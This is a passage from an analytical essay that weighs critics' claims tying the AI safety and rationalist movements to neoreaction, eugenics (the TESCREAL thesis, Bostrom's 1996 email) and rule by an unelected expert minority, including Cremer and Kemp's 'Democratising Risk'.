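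Alexander began with "human biodiversity", a label for claims that human groups have inherited differences in intelligence and temperament. Korman calls the whole field racist pseudoscience. Alexander thought it was "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct", and asked Brennan never to tell anyone he had said so. He credited neoreactionaries with other insights, such as that corporal punishment is better than the present system of punishment. He described their writing as a whole as "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold", and believed he could ignore the garbage.

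He also explained why he criticised neoreactionaries in public. Posts about neoreaction or gender brought his blog about five times as many visits and new followers as anything else. He wanted neoreactionaries to give up monarchy and feudalism but keep their criticisms of social justice. He also wanted to spread the ideas he thought were good. Becoming a reactionary himself would make that harder, and he called it stupid in any case. He also enjoyed having clever, unusual people in his comments.

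The email shows that Alexander wanted some of what neoreactionaries said to spread, and that he hid his opinion about the idea at the top of his list. This disproves the defence that he engaged with them only to refute them. But the email doesn't show that he was secretly a monarchist, since monarchy was among the things he hoped they would drop, and he said much the same in public.

Alexander's remarks on crime are more damaging to him than they first appear, because he had already warned readers against the kind of figure he repeats. He told Brennan that "Michael", presumably Anissimov, had alerted him to a tenfold rise in crime over the past century. Just the previous October, he had explained in the Slate Star Codex FAQ that more police record more crime, so murder is the safest comparison. He noted that Britain's murder rate of 1.2 per 100,000 was slightly below the Victorian average.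 Korman argues that Alexander was wrong to think he could tune out the garbage, and he apparently failed to do so here.

According to Kiera Havens, whom Korman quotes, Alexander posted a categorical denial on another of his websites, but she doesn't say which parts of the email he denied. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, he writes that he enjoyed Yarvin's blog in 2013 without agreeing with it, and that he had hoped neoreactionaries would keep its good parts and build something useful. That matches the email's comments on monarchy, but he doesn't mention race in the post.

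Korman wants people to shun Alexander's work but doubts that Alexander is a reactionary in disguise. He thinks Alexander's liberalism is sincere, and he finds one of Alexander's essays defending liberalism moving. He believes Alexander's confidence in his own judgement made him useful to people he disagreed with.

### Alexander's case against neoreaction

Earlier in 2013, Alexander had published a sympathetic summary of reactionary thought. According to the blog Isegoria, it passed the "ideological Turing test", meaning that reactionaries could have thought one of them wrote it. Alexander worried that he had summarized the ideas too well, and in October he published the FAQ as his rebuttal.

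Much of the FAQ tests Anissimov's claim that modern society is in severe decline. Alexander found that the American suicide rate fell by about 20 per cent between 1960 and 2002, and that Britain's peaked in 1905. Happiness had risen since 1946 in 19 of the 26 countries with long-term data. He gave crime special attention because Yarvin had used it to argue that security must always come before liberty. Because murder was so rare, Alexander saw no reason to give any government unlimited power to fight it.

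The neoreactionary blogger Foseti, quoted in Isegoria's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), replied that he had never seen a reactionary argue that everything was getting worse. Alexander could cite Anissimov as a counterexample, but in March 2014 he added a note conceding that he had wrongly treated Anissimov as typical. Sandifer complains that the FAQ gets lost in small details and never offers a broad criticism, unlike the sympathetic essay, which she thinks was better. If she is right, some readers will have found the case for neoreaction more memorable than the rebuttal.

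By 2025 Yarvin was supporting Donald Trump, and in *Moldbug Sold Out* Alexander accused him of abandoning his own safeguards. In his early posts, Yarvin had warned that right-wing populism was how reaction produced Hitler, told his followers never to campaign for power, and insisted on a board that could remove the ruler. Alexander drew up sixteen conditions from those posts and scored the Trump administration at zero. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, he adds that neoreactionaries had set out to make conservatism the party of competent elites, just before Trump turned conservatism against those elites.

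Alexander calls the original design interesting as speculative fiction, but he also gives a reason why it would fail. Yarvin likes to point out that companies such as Apple run well under a single boss. Alexander answers that they can do so because a government enforces their rules. A ruler who commands the police has nobody above him to enforce the rules, which is why constitutions divide power. One of Alexander's readers objected more bluntly that a plan for "authoritarianism plus 20 moving parts" to prevent its failures is simply authoritarianism.

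### Whether debate helped the neoreactionaries

Rationalists disagreed about whether to have these arguments at all. In the long LessWrong thread, one member wanted to dismiss neoreaction, giving it as much credence as creationism. Another answered that people had refuted creationism long before LessWrong existed, but somebody still had to refute neoreaction. A third had upvoted a neoreactionary's comment because it was clear and answered the question, and would have done the same for a social justice campaigner. This member also recognized that outsiders could mistake such votes for support.

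Alexander, writing as Yvain, described how LessWrong's association with neoreaction reinforced itself. Somebody links the site with neoreactionaries, "even though there are like ten of them here total". People then arrive to question them, the discussion strengthens the link, and more people come. He asked everyone to take the subject to Slate Star Codex, where his reputation had already suffered. This spared LessWrong further association, but it also invited neoreactionaries to the blog that critics would later call a recruiting ground.

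Debating an idea isn't endorsing it, and a community that refused to read its opponents would learn little about them. But even a hostile essay brings attention to little-known writers. In the email, Alexander told Brennan that his own FAQ might have inspired some of the recent press interest in neoreaction, and he seems to have counted this as a success.

The rationalists' attention probably helped Yarvin more than Harvard's did a decade later, because he was still obscure. One LessWrong member recalled that the site was then the only place to read about neoreaction outside the neoreactionaries' own small circle of blogs. By the time Yarvin debated a distinguished political theorist at Harvard, he was already "the toast of DC", with admirers who included Vice President J.D. Vance. The Hedgehog Review's *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment* called the event "highly satisfactory" as a meme,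 though not as a debate, and described the pairing of the two as unreal.

### Shared readers, shared ideas and AI safety's priorities

Neoreaction and the rationalist blogs shared readers and some ideas. One LessWrong member argued that the site's teaching prepared people for neoreaction, because once they saw the world as a collection of optimising systems with no guarantee of fairness, they could easily come to see democracy as a "massive cybernetic failure mode". Neoreactionaries also borrowed the site's jargon. But most people who learned to think this way on LessWrong did not become monarchists, and the same ideas can support the opposite politics. Anyone who expects officials to follow their incentives should be especially nervous about a ruler with no rivals.

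To show an effect on AI safety, critics would need to find a research agenda or policy that depends on the premise that the public should not rule. The most likely candidate is the institute's old plan to assemble a small team and build a friendly AI itself. The plan was authoritarian in the sense that it would have changed everyone's life without their consent. But the institute's reason was the fear that someone else would build an unfriendly AI first, and a democrat can share that fear. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to serve the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, whereas Yarvin's government would answer to its shareholders. Yarvin also can't have been the source of the plan, because the institute had set out to build AI in 2000, years before he appeared on Overcoming Bias.

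The movement's present methods are even further from Yarvin's. He told reactionaries to renounce press releases, lawsuits, journalism, campaign contributions and internships at nonprofits, which make up much of what AI safety campaigners do. MIRI asks existing governments to sign a treaty. Its staff also worry that a few people could gain control of a superintelligence and that nobody could remove them. Yarvin wanted a board that could dismiss the ruler, but his locked weapons would have left everyone else powerless to do so.

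None of these critics names an AI safety agenda or policy that rests on an anti-democratic premise, and neither MIRI's treaty nor Bostrom's paper on surveillance contains such a premise. The blogs could still have affected the movement more slowly. Brennan says Slate Star Codex was far more welcoming to the far right than to campaigners for social justice. If that drove away people on the left who might have joined the movement, its priorities could have shifted without anyone adopting Yarvin's views. Nobody in the dispute has tried to measure this effect.

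### What the neoreactionary link proves

The claim that these writers held neoreactionary views is wrong about Yudkowsky, according to one of his sharpest critics. The evidence shows that Hanson was curious about Yarvin, but not that he agreed with him. Alexander privately held some of the views that critics attribute to him, particularly on race, but he was a popular writer in the community, not one of the people who set the AI safety movement's agenda.

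Neoreactionaries influenced what some rationalists read and argued about, and the rationalists helped to make them better known. But the evidence that neoreactionaries influenced AI safety is limited to Anissimov's old job. Nor does neoreaction make the movement's current proposals any more authoritarian. There are good arguments against the treaty's inspections and airstrikes that do not involve Yarvin.

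In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), Alexander drew a comparison with Margaret Sanger, the birth-control campaigner. She was an avowed eugenicist, but he thought this a poor criticism of Planned Parenthood today. An organisation can keep a founder's assumptions for a long time, so her views are a reason to check whether it still holds them. On the rationalist blogs, the neoreactionary assumptions belonged mostly to commenters, and whether a superintelligence would be dangerous does not depend on those assumptions.

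## The charge that AI safety descends from eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve humanity by influencing who has children or which traits those children are born with. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of twentieth-century British and American eugenics. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Their charge extends to people who want to build "safe AGI". Critics reply that Gebru and Torres blame people for their intellectual ancestors and group bitter opponents under one label.

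### Seven ideologies in one acronym

The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to shorten sentences. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres recalls that early drafts repeatedly explained that Bostrom was a transhumanist and former Extropian who wrote about the Singularity, shaped two other movements and co-founded longtermism, and that it was quicker to call him a "TESCREAList". Gebru had proposed the collaboration, and she said at an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that her main interest was eugenics.

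Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper for general readers, lists the seven ideologies and the people and institutions that connect them.

| Ideology | Central idea | People and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Humans should use technology to become something better | Julian Huxley, Max More, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and life can expand without limit, helped by free markets | More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
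| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon cause a break in human history | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Open Philanthropy |
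| Longtermism | The far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, the Future of Humanity Institute |

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The seven ideologies belong together, because the same people and institutions run through them.
2. Transhumanism, the oldest of the modern ones, came out of eugenics.
3. Eugenicists' attitudes to intelligence and race survived among its followers.
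4. Those followers started the race to build AGI and still drive it.
5. The pursuit of AGI therefore carries those attitudes, even when the people pursuing it talk about safety.

### The evidence for each step

The groups do overlap. Bostrom appears under four of Globaia's seven headings and Yudkowsky under three. Torres adds that an Extropian coined the word "singularitarian", and that Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism fits the charge less well. Torres points out that Ord had joined Bostrom's institute, and had written an article with him defending transhumanism, before that movement existed. But according to Ough, an argument of Peter Singer's changed Ord's life. Singer held that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should spend the same money to save a child far away, a principle that has nothing to do with improving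 the species.

The link between transhumanism and eugenics depends heavily on Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. The connection is real, since he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The organised transhumanist movement began about thirty years later, when Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute. Gebru and Torres describe the movement as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose the improvements that states once imposed. The absence of the word "eugenics" from the movement's name proves little either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that eugenics societies around the world renamed themselves after the Second World War because of the association with Nazi Germany.

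For the survival of the old attitudes, Globaia's guide lists several pieces of evidence of uneven quality:

- In 1996 leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the media would call transhumanists racists and neo-eugenicists.
- In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones.
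- Prominent rationalists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who writes about race and IQ.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for people called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and that only an IQ above 120 could earn any. People working on AI scored highest, and those working on poverty or climate scored low.

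The mailing-list messages are good evidence about the people who wrote them. Bostrom's 2002 paper matters more, because in it a founder put a traditional eugenic worry on the movement's own list of dangers. But he played it down, noting that IQ scores had been rising and that natural selection works too slowly to matter before other changes overtake it. PELTIV shows that at least some organisers considered ranking people by IQ, which could have affected who got jobs and attention. But it did not concern heredity or who should have children, and overvaluing IQ does not by itself make someone a eugenicist.

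Torres has a good case that the same circle helped start the AGI race. Goertzel popularised the term "AGI", which he got from Shane Legg, a former employee who went on to co-found DeepMind. The Singularity Summit helped DeepMind get its first money from Peter Thiel. Torres also says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was an early effective altruist and that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky inspired him to work on AI.

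To show that AGI research carries eugenic values, a critic would still have to find those values in decisions about what to build or whom to protect. Gebru and Torres say that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement and produce harmful systems. But systems can discriminate for other reasons, such as prejudice in their training data, even if the engineers who build them have never heard of Huxley.

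Their best argument about safety doesn't depend on history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to test a system with a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system like AGI. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead. Someone could accept this advice while rejecting everything they say about eugenics. MIRI's draft treaty comes close to it.

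### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student in London who occasionally posted to the Extropians' mailing list. In a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites", adding that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then said that speaking like that wouldn't go well with most people because they would take it as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to illustrate what they would hear. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quotes the message.

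Torres found the email in 2022. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material, and on 9 January 2023 he posted the email himself with an apology. Torres described it later that month in the first article of the series *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*.

In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and recalled apologising within 24 hours of sending it. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He said he had no expertise or particular interest in whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and left the question to others. He wrote that he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favours giving parents wide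 choice over genetic screening and selection, including for some enhancements.

### The reaction and Oxford's inquiry

Effective altruists argued about the apology at length. The main thread on their forum drew 211 comments, according to EA Forum's *Bostrom apology*. Habiba Banu, a member of the community, wrote in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* that she found debates about race and IQ exceptionally hard and did not want to belong to a community that held them without empathy and rigour. Her post received the highest score of the four posts the forum lists first.

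Commenters under Banu's post disagreed sharply. One thought the email was already offensive in the 1990s and found the apology defensive because it stressed the email's age. Another asked whether Bostrom was supposed to lie about how he saw ambiguous evidence. Another member, whose reaction appears in *Linkpost*, thought the apology read like damage control and suspected that Bostrom might still hold the old view to some degree.

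The chair of Oxford's philosophy faculty board told students that she was "appalled and upset" by the email, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom*. The university investigated, and on 10 August 2023 it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist or think that he held racist views, and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom added this passage to the apology on his website. He selected the extract, which has a cut in the middle and gives the university's conclusion but not its evidence.

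### What the email is evidence for

Bostrom asserted a racist belief in his 1996 email. His claim that it never represented his views is hard to reconcile with his writing that he thought the sentence was true, unless he was exaggerating to make a point about style. His apology would have been clearer if it had said that the central sentence was false, rather than only rejecting the message as a whole. He may have refused to take a position on genes because he didn't know, or because he had an opinion he preferred not to discuss. Oxford's finding supports the more charitable interpretation.

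The evidence that eugenic ideas influenced the movement is much weaker. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected the email with Bostrom's later worry about dysgenic pressures. The connection is reasonable, since both treat intelligence as very important and as differing between groups of people. But if that worry had shaped the movement, some of its money or research would probably have gone into birth rates or heredity. Instead, the movement grew while Bostrom's institute was dropping human enhancement, the early interest closest to eugenics.

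The affair may have affected who felt welcome in AI safety. A Black student who read the email, and then a long thread about whether its claim was true, would have had good reason to look for a different field. Nobody quoted here measured that effect.

### Opponents under one label

Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths of those it could have saved. Gebru and Torres count both as TESCREALists. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that the label captures something the two men share. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread among the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in elections, which would make them look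 alike to a medieval peasant.

Torres compares Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement to speed AI up, rather than with Andreessen. In Torres's account, both men want superintelligence to colonise the universe and build a civilisation of digital minds. The only important difference, according to Torres, is that Yudkowsky wants the superintelligence to share human values, so he would delay it until researchers know how to ensure that it does. Torres calls the hostility between the two men the narcissism of small differences.

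That account is a poor guide to what the two men want from governments now, though it may be fair about what they hope for in a thousand years. Yudkowsky's institute drafted a treaty that would forbid what Verdon wants to build, which Yudkowsky thinks would lead to disaster.

Torres also compares the seven ideologies to places on a large wall map. Up close they are separate, but from across the room they merge into one cluster, while Gebru's and Torres's own views remain more than five feet away. On a map of AI policy, however, Torres would be much closer to Yudkowsky than Verdon would be. Ozy Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan also complains that Torres criticises Yudkowsky for accepting military strikes but doesn't explain how anyone would enforce a moratorium without some threat of force.

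### Shared ancestors and shared beliefs

A related complaint is that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven ideologies as if they accepted them all. Ozy Brennan says it is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists. Torres denies ever claiming that all TESCREALists are the same, and says that a TESCREAList must believe people ought to create a new posthuman species, whether by transforming themselves or by building machines to succeed them. Some effective altruists would not meet this condition, though Torres allows that Gebru may see this differently.

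The condition makes the thesis clearer and narrower. It excludes anyone who fears AI but would be content for humans to remain as they are, even if that person has worked with many former Extropians. Applying the thesis to the AI safety movement as a whole would require knowing how many of its members want a posthuman future. Torres estimates that "nearly everyone" in Silicon Valley does, while a reader of the essay guessed 5 to 10 per cent of adults there and fewer than 20 per cent of employees at technology companies, but neither gave any data.

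Torres proposes a different test, challenging sceptics to explain, without mentioning all seven ideologies, how the race to superintelligence began. This is difficult, but a history of almost any large project would have to mention many groups whose opinions the participants never shared. It would be more informative to ask which ideologies made a difference, for example whether DeepMind would have existed if Goertzel had never written about cosmism. A critic could test the thesis by looking for AI researchers with no connection to these ideologies and checking whether they pursued the same goal in the same way.

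The word is also pejorative. Torres admits that the two introduced it for people they consider "deeply problematic (racist, sexist, etc.)" and dangerous. One reader objected that the essay carefully documents the shared vision of the future but gives no sources for the accusations of racism. Another suggested "posthumanist" as a plainer name, and Torres replied that academics already use that word for something else.

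### Eugenics by the state and enhancement by choice

Twentieth-century eugenicists used the power of the state, and in Germany their programme ended in mass murder. Bostrom wants to let parents choose, and his defenders think this difference is decisive. *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, an essay published partly in response to the accusations against Bostrom, argues that most people already accept practices that a broad definition of eugenics would include. If that is true, we learn very little about someone from hearing that they are a eugenicist in this broad sense.

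Torres answers that transhumanism is "eugenics on steroids", because the old eugenicists merely wanted to perfect the species and transhumanists want to replace it. This describes a larger ambition but doesn't address coercion, which made the earlier programmes criminal. But defining eugenics as coercion would settle the question too easily, because many eugenicists hoped to persuade people, and a society can put heavy pressure on parents without passing a law.

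*Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, a rationalist essay, argues that the core of eugenics is the belief that some traits are good and others bad for everyone, and that society should therefore make sure children have the good ones. Once people accept a single standard, they can easily start ranking families and races by it, or forbidding parents to depart from it. Belief in such a standard is a better test of eugenics than coercion alone, and not all transhumanists clearly pass it. Someone who treats higher intelligence as an improvement for everybody has adopted part of a single standard, even if they would never force it on anyone.

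### Does the case for alignment need transhumanism?

Transhumanism certainly led the founders to AI. Yudkowsky started his institute to create superintelligence, and Ough reports that as early as 2001 Bostrom was writing that machine intelligence could interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. Part of the danger, on that account, was that humans might never become posthuman.

The argument for alignment that people make today can do without that idea:

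1. Companies may soon build AI that is better than people at most of the things that give people power, such as planning, persuasion and science.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure such a system has the goals its makers intend.
3. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to stop people from switching it off, and might kill them.
4. It would be very bad if everyone died.
5. So developers should solve the problem before they build the system, or not build it.

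The argument doesn't assume that humans should become posthuman, that intelligence is hereditary, or that clever people are worth more than others. Someone who opposes all genetic enhancement could accept every step. "Intelligence" in the first step means the ability to get things done, so the argument would be unaffected if IQ tests turned out to be worthless.

The argument also doesn't need the enormous future populations of longtermist writing. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, enough that their interests can outweigh any other concern. But a 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today already amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Ozy Brennan similarly argues that whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI could cause extinction within thirty years, regardless of what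 they believe about future generations.

Transhumanism does matter to the last step, which is explaining why anyone should build superintelligence if it is dangerous. Many people who want to align it say it could abolish disease, ageing and scarcity, and Yudkowsky still hopes for such a future. Without that hope, the warning would still stand, but the case for eventually building superintelligence would be weaker. Gebru and Torres's thesis therefore applies better to the companies developing superintelligence, and to the researchers who want to help them do it safely, than to campaigners who want it stopped.

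### Anti-Blackness and the scope of AI safety research

In their November 2026 paper *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro combine the thesis with the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter to explain what AI safety researchers leave out. Wynter argues that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as representing all humanity and defines Black people as his opposite. On Silva and Oduro's view, the scope of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias.

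Silva and Oduro had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and stated beforehand which results would contradict their expectations. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 per cent of safety papers, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. The researchers also identified 254 papers focused on race, 3 of which described racial harm in the language of safety.

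Part of this result follows from the definitions. The models read only titles and abstracts and put each paper into a single class. Work on discrimination belonged to "ethics", while "safety" meant misalignment, misuse, loss of control and similar dangers. A study of racial bias in a chatbot would usually have counted as ethics, leaving few such studies among the safety papers. Silva and Oduro call the definitions their main design decision. The small number of race-focused papers that use safety language is better evidence, because it shows that authors themselves keep the subjects apart.

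The separation also has practical consequences. Most of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have none for a model that treats racial groups differently. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. A Black patient is in danger, in the ordinary sense, when a hospital's algorithm fails to refer them for treatment.

The counts don't show that eugenics caused the gap. Silva and Oduro call the omission "not an accident, then, but a feature of the communities' intellectual roots", and they rely on Gebru and Torres for their account of those roots. Geoffrey Hinton, one of their own examples, called superintelligent machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but he did not come to AI through the Extropians. People can rank extinction above discrimination because they think extinction is likely. They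 may be wrong about that, or too quick to assume that a society must choose between the two, but eugenics isn't needed to explain their ranking.

### Maréchal's "technofascism"

Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, makes the TESCREAL thesis part of a larger political accusation. She uses the word "technofascism" for a worldview with two main components, an "AI cult" and the Dark Enlightenment, another name for Curtis Yarvin's neoreaction. The cult, as she describes it, expects all-knowing machines to solve humanity's problems and eventually take its place. She used to think such ideas were too odd to be worth debating, but changed her mind in 2025 because "the kooks are now in power".

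Maréchal's main example is Elon Musk. She notes that he has spread hate speech and disinformation, spent money on elections, helped end American aid programmes, and predicted that AI will be smarter than all of humanity within five years. She argues that the billionaires who hold these beliefs want to replace democracy with their own rule over people whose labour they no longer need. In *Technofascism*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2026) also finds "striking resemblances" between the new technologies of control and historical fascism, though claiming a resemblance is weaker than claiming a shared ideology.

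Musk has funded AI safety research and called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, but his conduct is mainly good evidence about him. The political project Maréchal describes depends on building superintelligence as fast as possible and keeping it in a few hands, which MIRI's staff want to prevent. She also treats the belief that AI is the most transformative technology of all time as a product of the cult, which leaves little room for the possibility that people hold it because of the evidence. When Senator Bernie Sanders warned that humanity could lose control of AI, Maréchal spoke on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 of his "descent into doomerism". Sanders had blamed the danger on the richest people in the world building "a runaway train with no brakes", which is close to her own complaint.

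### The four claims and the eugenics charge

The claim about the founders' beliefs has some support. Bostrom expressed a racist belief in 1996, and he still favours a kind of genetic choice that some definitions of eugenics include. He rejects eugenics in the ordinary sense, and the evidence here does not show that Yudkowsky ever supported it.

Transhumanism influenced the movement from the beginning by bringing its founders to AI and giving them a reason to want superintelligence. There is little evidence that eugenic ideas about race or heredity came with it and changed the movement's priorities. A fascination with IQ left clearer traces, such as PELTIV, and may well have narrowed the range of people who joined.

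MIRI's proposed treaty contains nothing about reproduction or heredity. Silva and Oduro's criticism is about consent, because the people who decide which dangers count are rarely those AI already harms. That is a reason to add those harms to the safety frameworks and to let more people write the frameworks. It does not make the warnings about superintelligence less credible. If Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can properly test such a system, their argument supports those warnings.

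## The charge of rule by an unelected expert minority

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp accused their own field of making choices for all of humanity based on values few people share. Cremer and Kemp worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Others inside or near the movement have since complained about how it gathers money, jobs and influence over governments. They object that a small group decides for everyone else without asking, but they don't accuse its members of wanting to abolish elections. Defenders reply that nobody can prevent a catastrophe without some influence, and that the movement gets most of its influence by persuading people.

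### The techno-utopian approach

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the original and by far the most influential way of studying existential risk. It combines three beliefs:

1. Transhumanism: it would be good for humans to turn into, or give rise to, beings with longer and richer lives.
2. Total utilitarianism: the best world is the one with the most wellbeing in total, so creating more happy people improves it.
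3. Strong longtermism: the effects of a choice on the far future can outweigh its effects on people alive now.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that not every work using the approach supports all of it. But Bostrom's early papers combine all three beliefs, and Cremer and Kemp find much of the combination in the field's best-known books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

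These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. If people lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Ord speaks more neutrally of humanity's "long-term potential" and wants people to work out what it is in a "Long Reflection", once they are safe. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can list the threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is.

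Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these values are rare is suggestive but thin. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, a broader group than utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. This shows that transhumanists came from a narrow group, but not how many other people would agree with them if asked. Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows how many would, and they accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct.

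The objection matters less for AI than for some other risks. Cremer and Kemp assume that most people would want to avoid extinction, whatever their idea of a good future. People with very different values can therefore oppose an AI that would kill everyone, though they may disagree about how much to give up to prevent it.

### Why the field rarely asked to stop AI

Cremer and Kemp's best example of values affecting policy is Ord's advice on AI in *The Precipice*. He considered AI the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years, yet he recommended research on aligned AI instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, repeated the advice to British policymakers.

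In a footnote, Cremer and Kemp observe that the same field is often willing to halt dangerous research in biology. Bans may be more feasible there, though they have seen no convincing argument for this. They suggest another explanation, that a techno-utopian future needs advanced AI but not experiments that make viruses deadlier. Yudkowsky fits the pattern, since he supported an international ban on such experiments before he called for one on AI.

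This is some of the better evidence that the founders' values influenced the movement's demands. Feasibility probably mattered too, because AI companies can expect enormous profits and virus laboratories cannot. MIRI also later called for a halt. Yudkowsky still hopes for a transhuman future but now wants AI development to stop, so his hopes may have delayed the demand for a ban but did not prevent it.

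### Emergency powers and pre-emptive force

Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do with warnings of extinction. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which rulers use an emergency to escape normal limits on their power and then keep the new powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which broadly underpins its present surveillance network, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of nuclear war led it to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp don't think most techno-utopians want such powers, but do expect aspiring autocrats to find the reasoning useful.

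Critics point to a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. Bostrom imagined a country that refused to accept international controls on tiny robots able to destroy the biosphere. He argued that merely deciding to develop the robots "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", which would justify violating the country's sovereignty before it could finish developing them.

MIRI's draft treaty uses the same reasoning, since it would let members attack a country outside the treaty that was about to develop superintelligence. The resemblance is much closer than the one between the treaty and Bostrom's surveillance system, but it doesn't prove that MIRI took the idea from him, because states had bombed their rivals' nuclear sites long before the treaty. Yudkowsky and Bostrom often corresponded, though, so the idea could easily have entered the movement that way.

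### What wider participation would involve

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the question of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures would be good. They consider the first partly scientific, but think the second depends on values that the public should help to choose. They would recruit researchers with more varied beliefs and backgrounds, survey citizens, and put policy recommendations before assemblies of ordinary people for discussion and approval.

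Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for making decisions about risk democratically. First, people who will bear a risk should help decide whether to take it. Second, a varied group can solve problems better than a uniform group of cleverer people, according to theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Third, voters can stop extreme plans, especially ones that would sacrifice them. Cremer and Kemp note that democracies have prevented famines, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching action.

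One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that they never discuss how to represent future generations, who cannot vote. Another thought that ignoring the interests of future people was itself undemocratic. This is a fair point about whose interests count, but it doesn't give longtermists authority to speak for future people, who did not appoint them.

An assembly also could not discover by voting whether the chance of extinction is 1 per cent or 50, though it could reasonably decide that a 1 per cent chance is too great a risk to take for cheaper medicine. Experts would still have to advise it, and whoever picked the experts would have a good deal of power.

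### The pressure not to publish

In a post announcing the paper, Cremer and Kemp called it the most emotionally draining paper they had written. It had gone through 28 versions, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of whom they chose because they were likely to be sceptical. They said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers denied that a techno-utopian approach existed, or that it dominated the field, and then tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars warned privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cut off money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

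Grant-makers quickly denied this. William MacAskill said he was sorry to hear of the pressure and offered to fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The head of EA Funds, another grant-maker, made a similar offer. Someone else wrote that whoever had issued the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

These replies are good evidence that the funders had no policy of punishing critics. But they came when the paper was already public and attracting attention, so they are weaker evidence of how the funders would treat a junior researcher whose complaint went unnoticed. When a few donors support most of a field, people may censor themselves even if no donor wants them to. In January 2023 another group of effective altruists published a long critique anonymously, saying they feared for their careers and funding.

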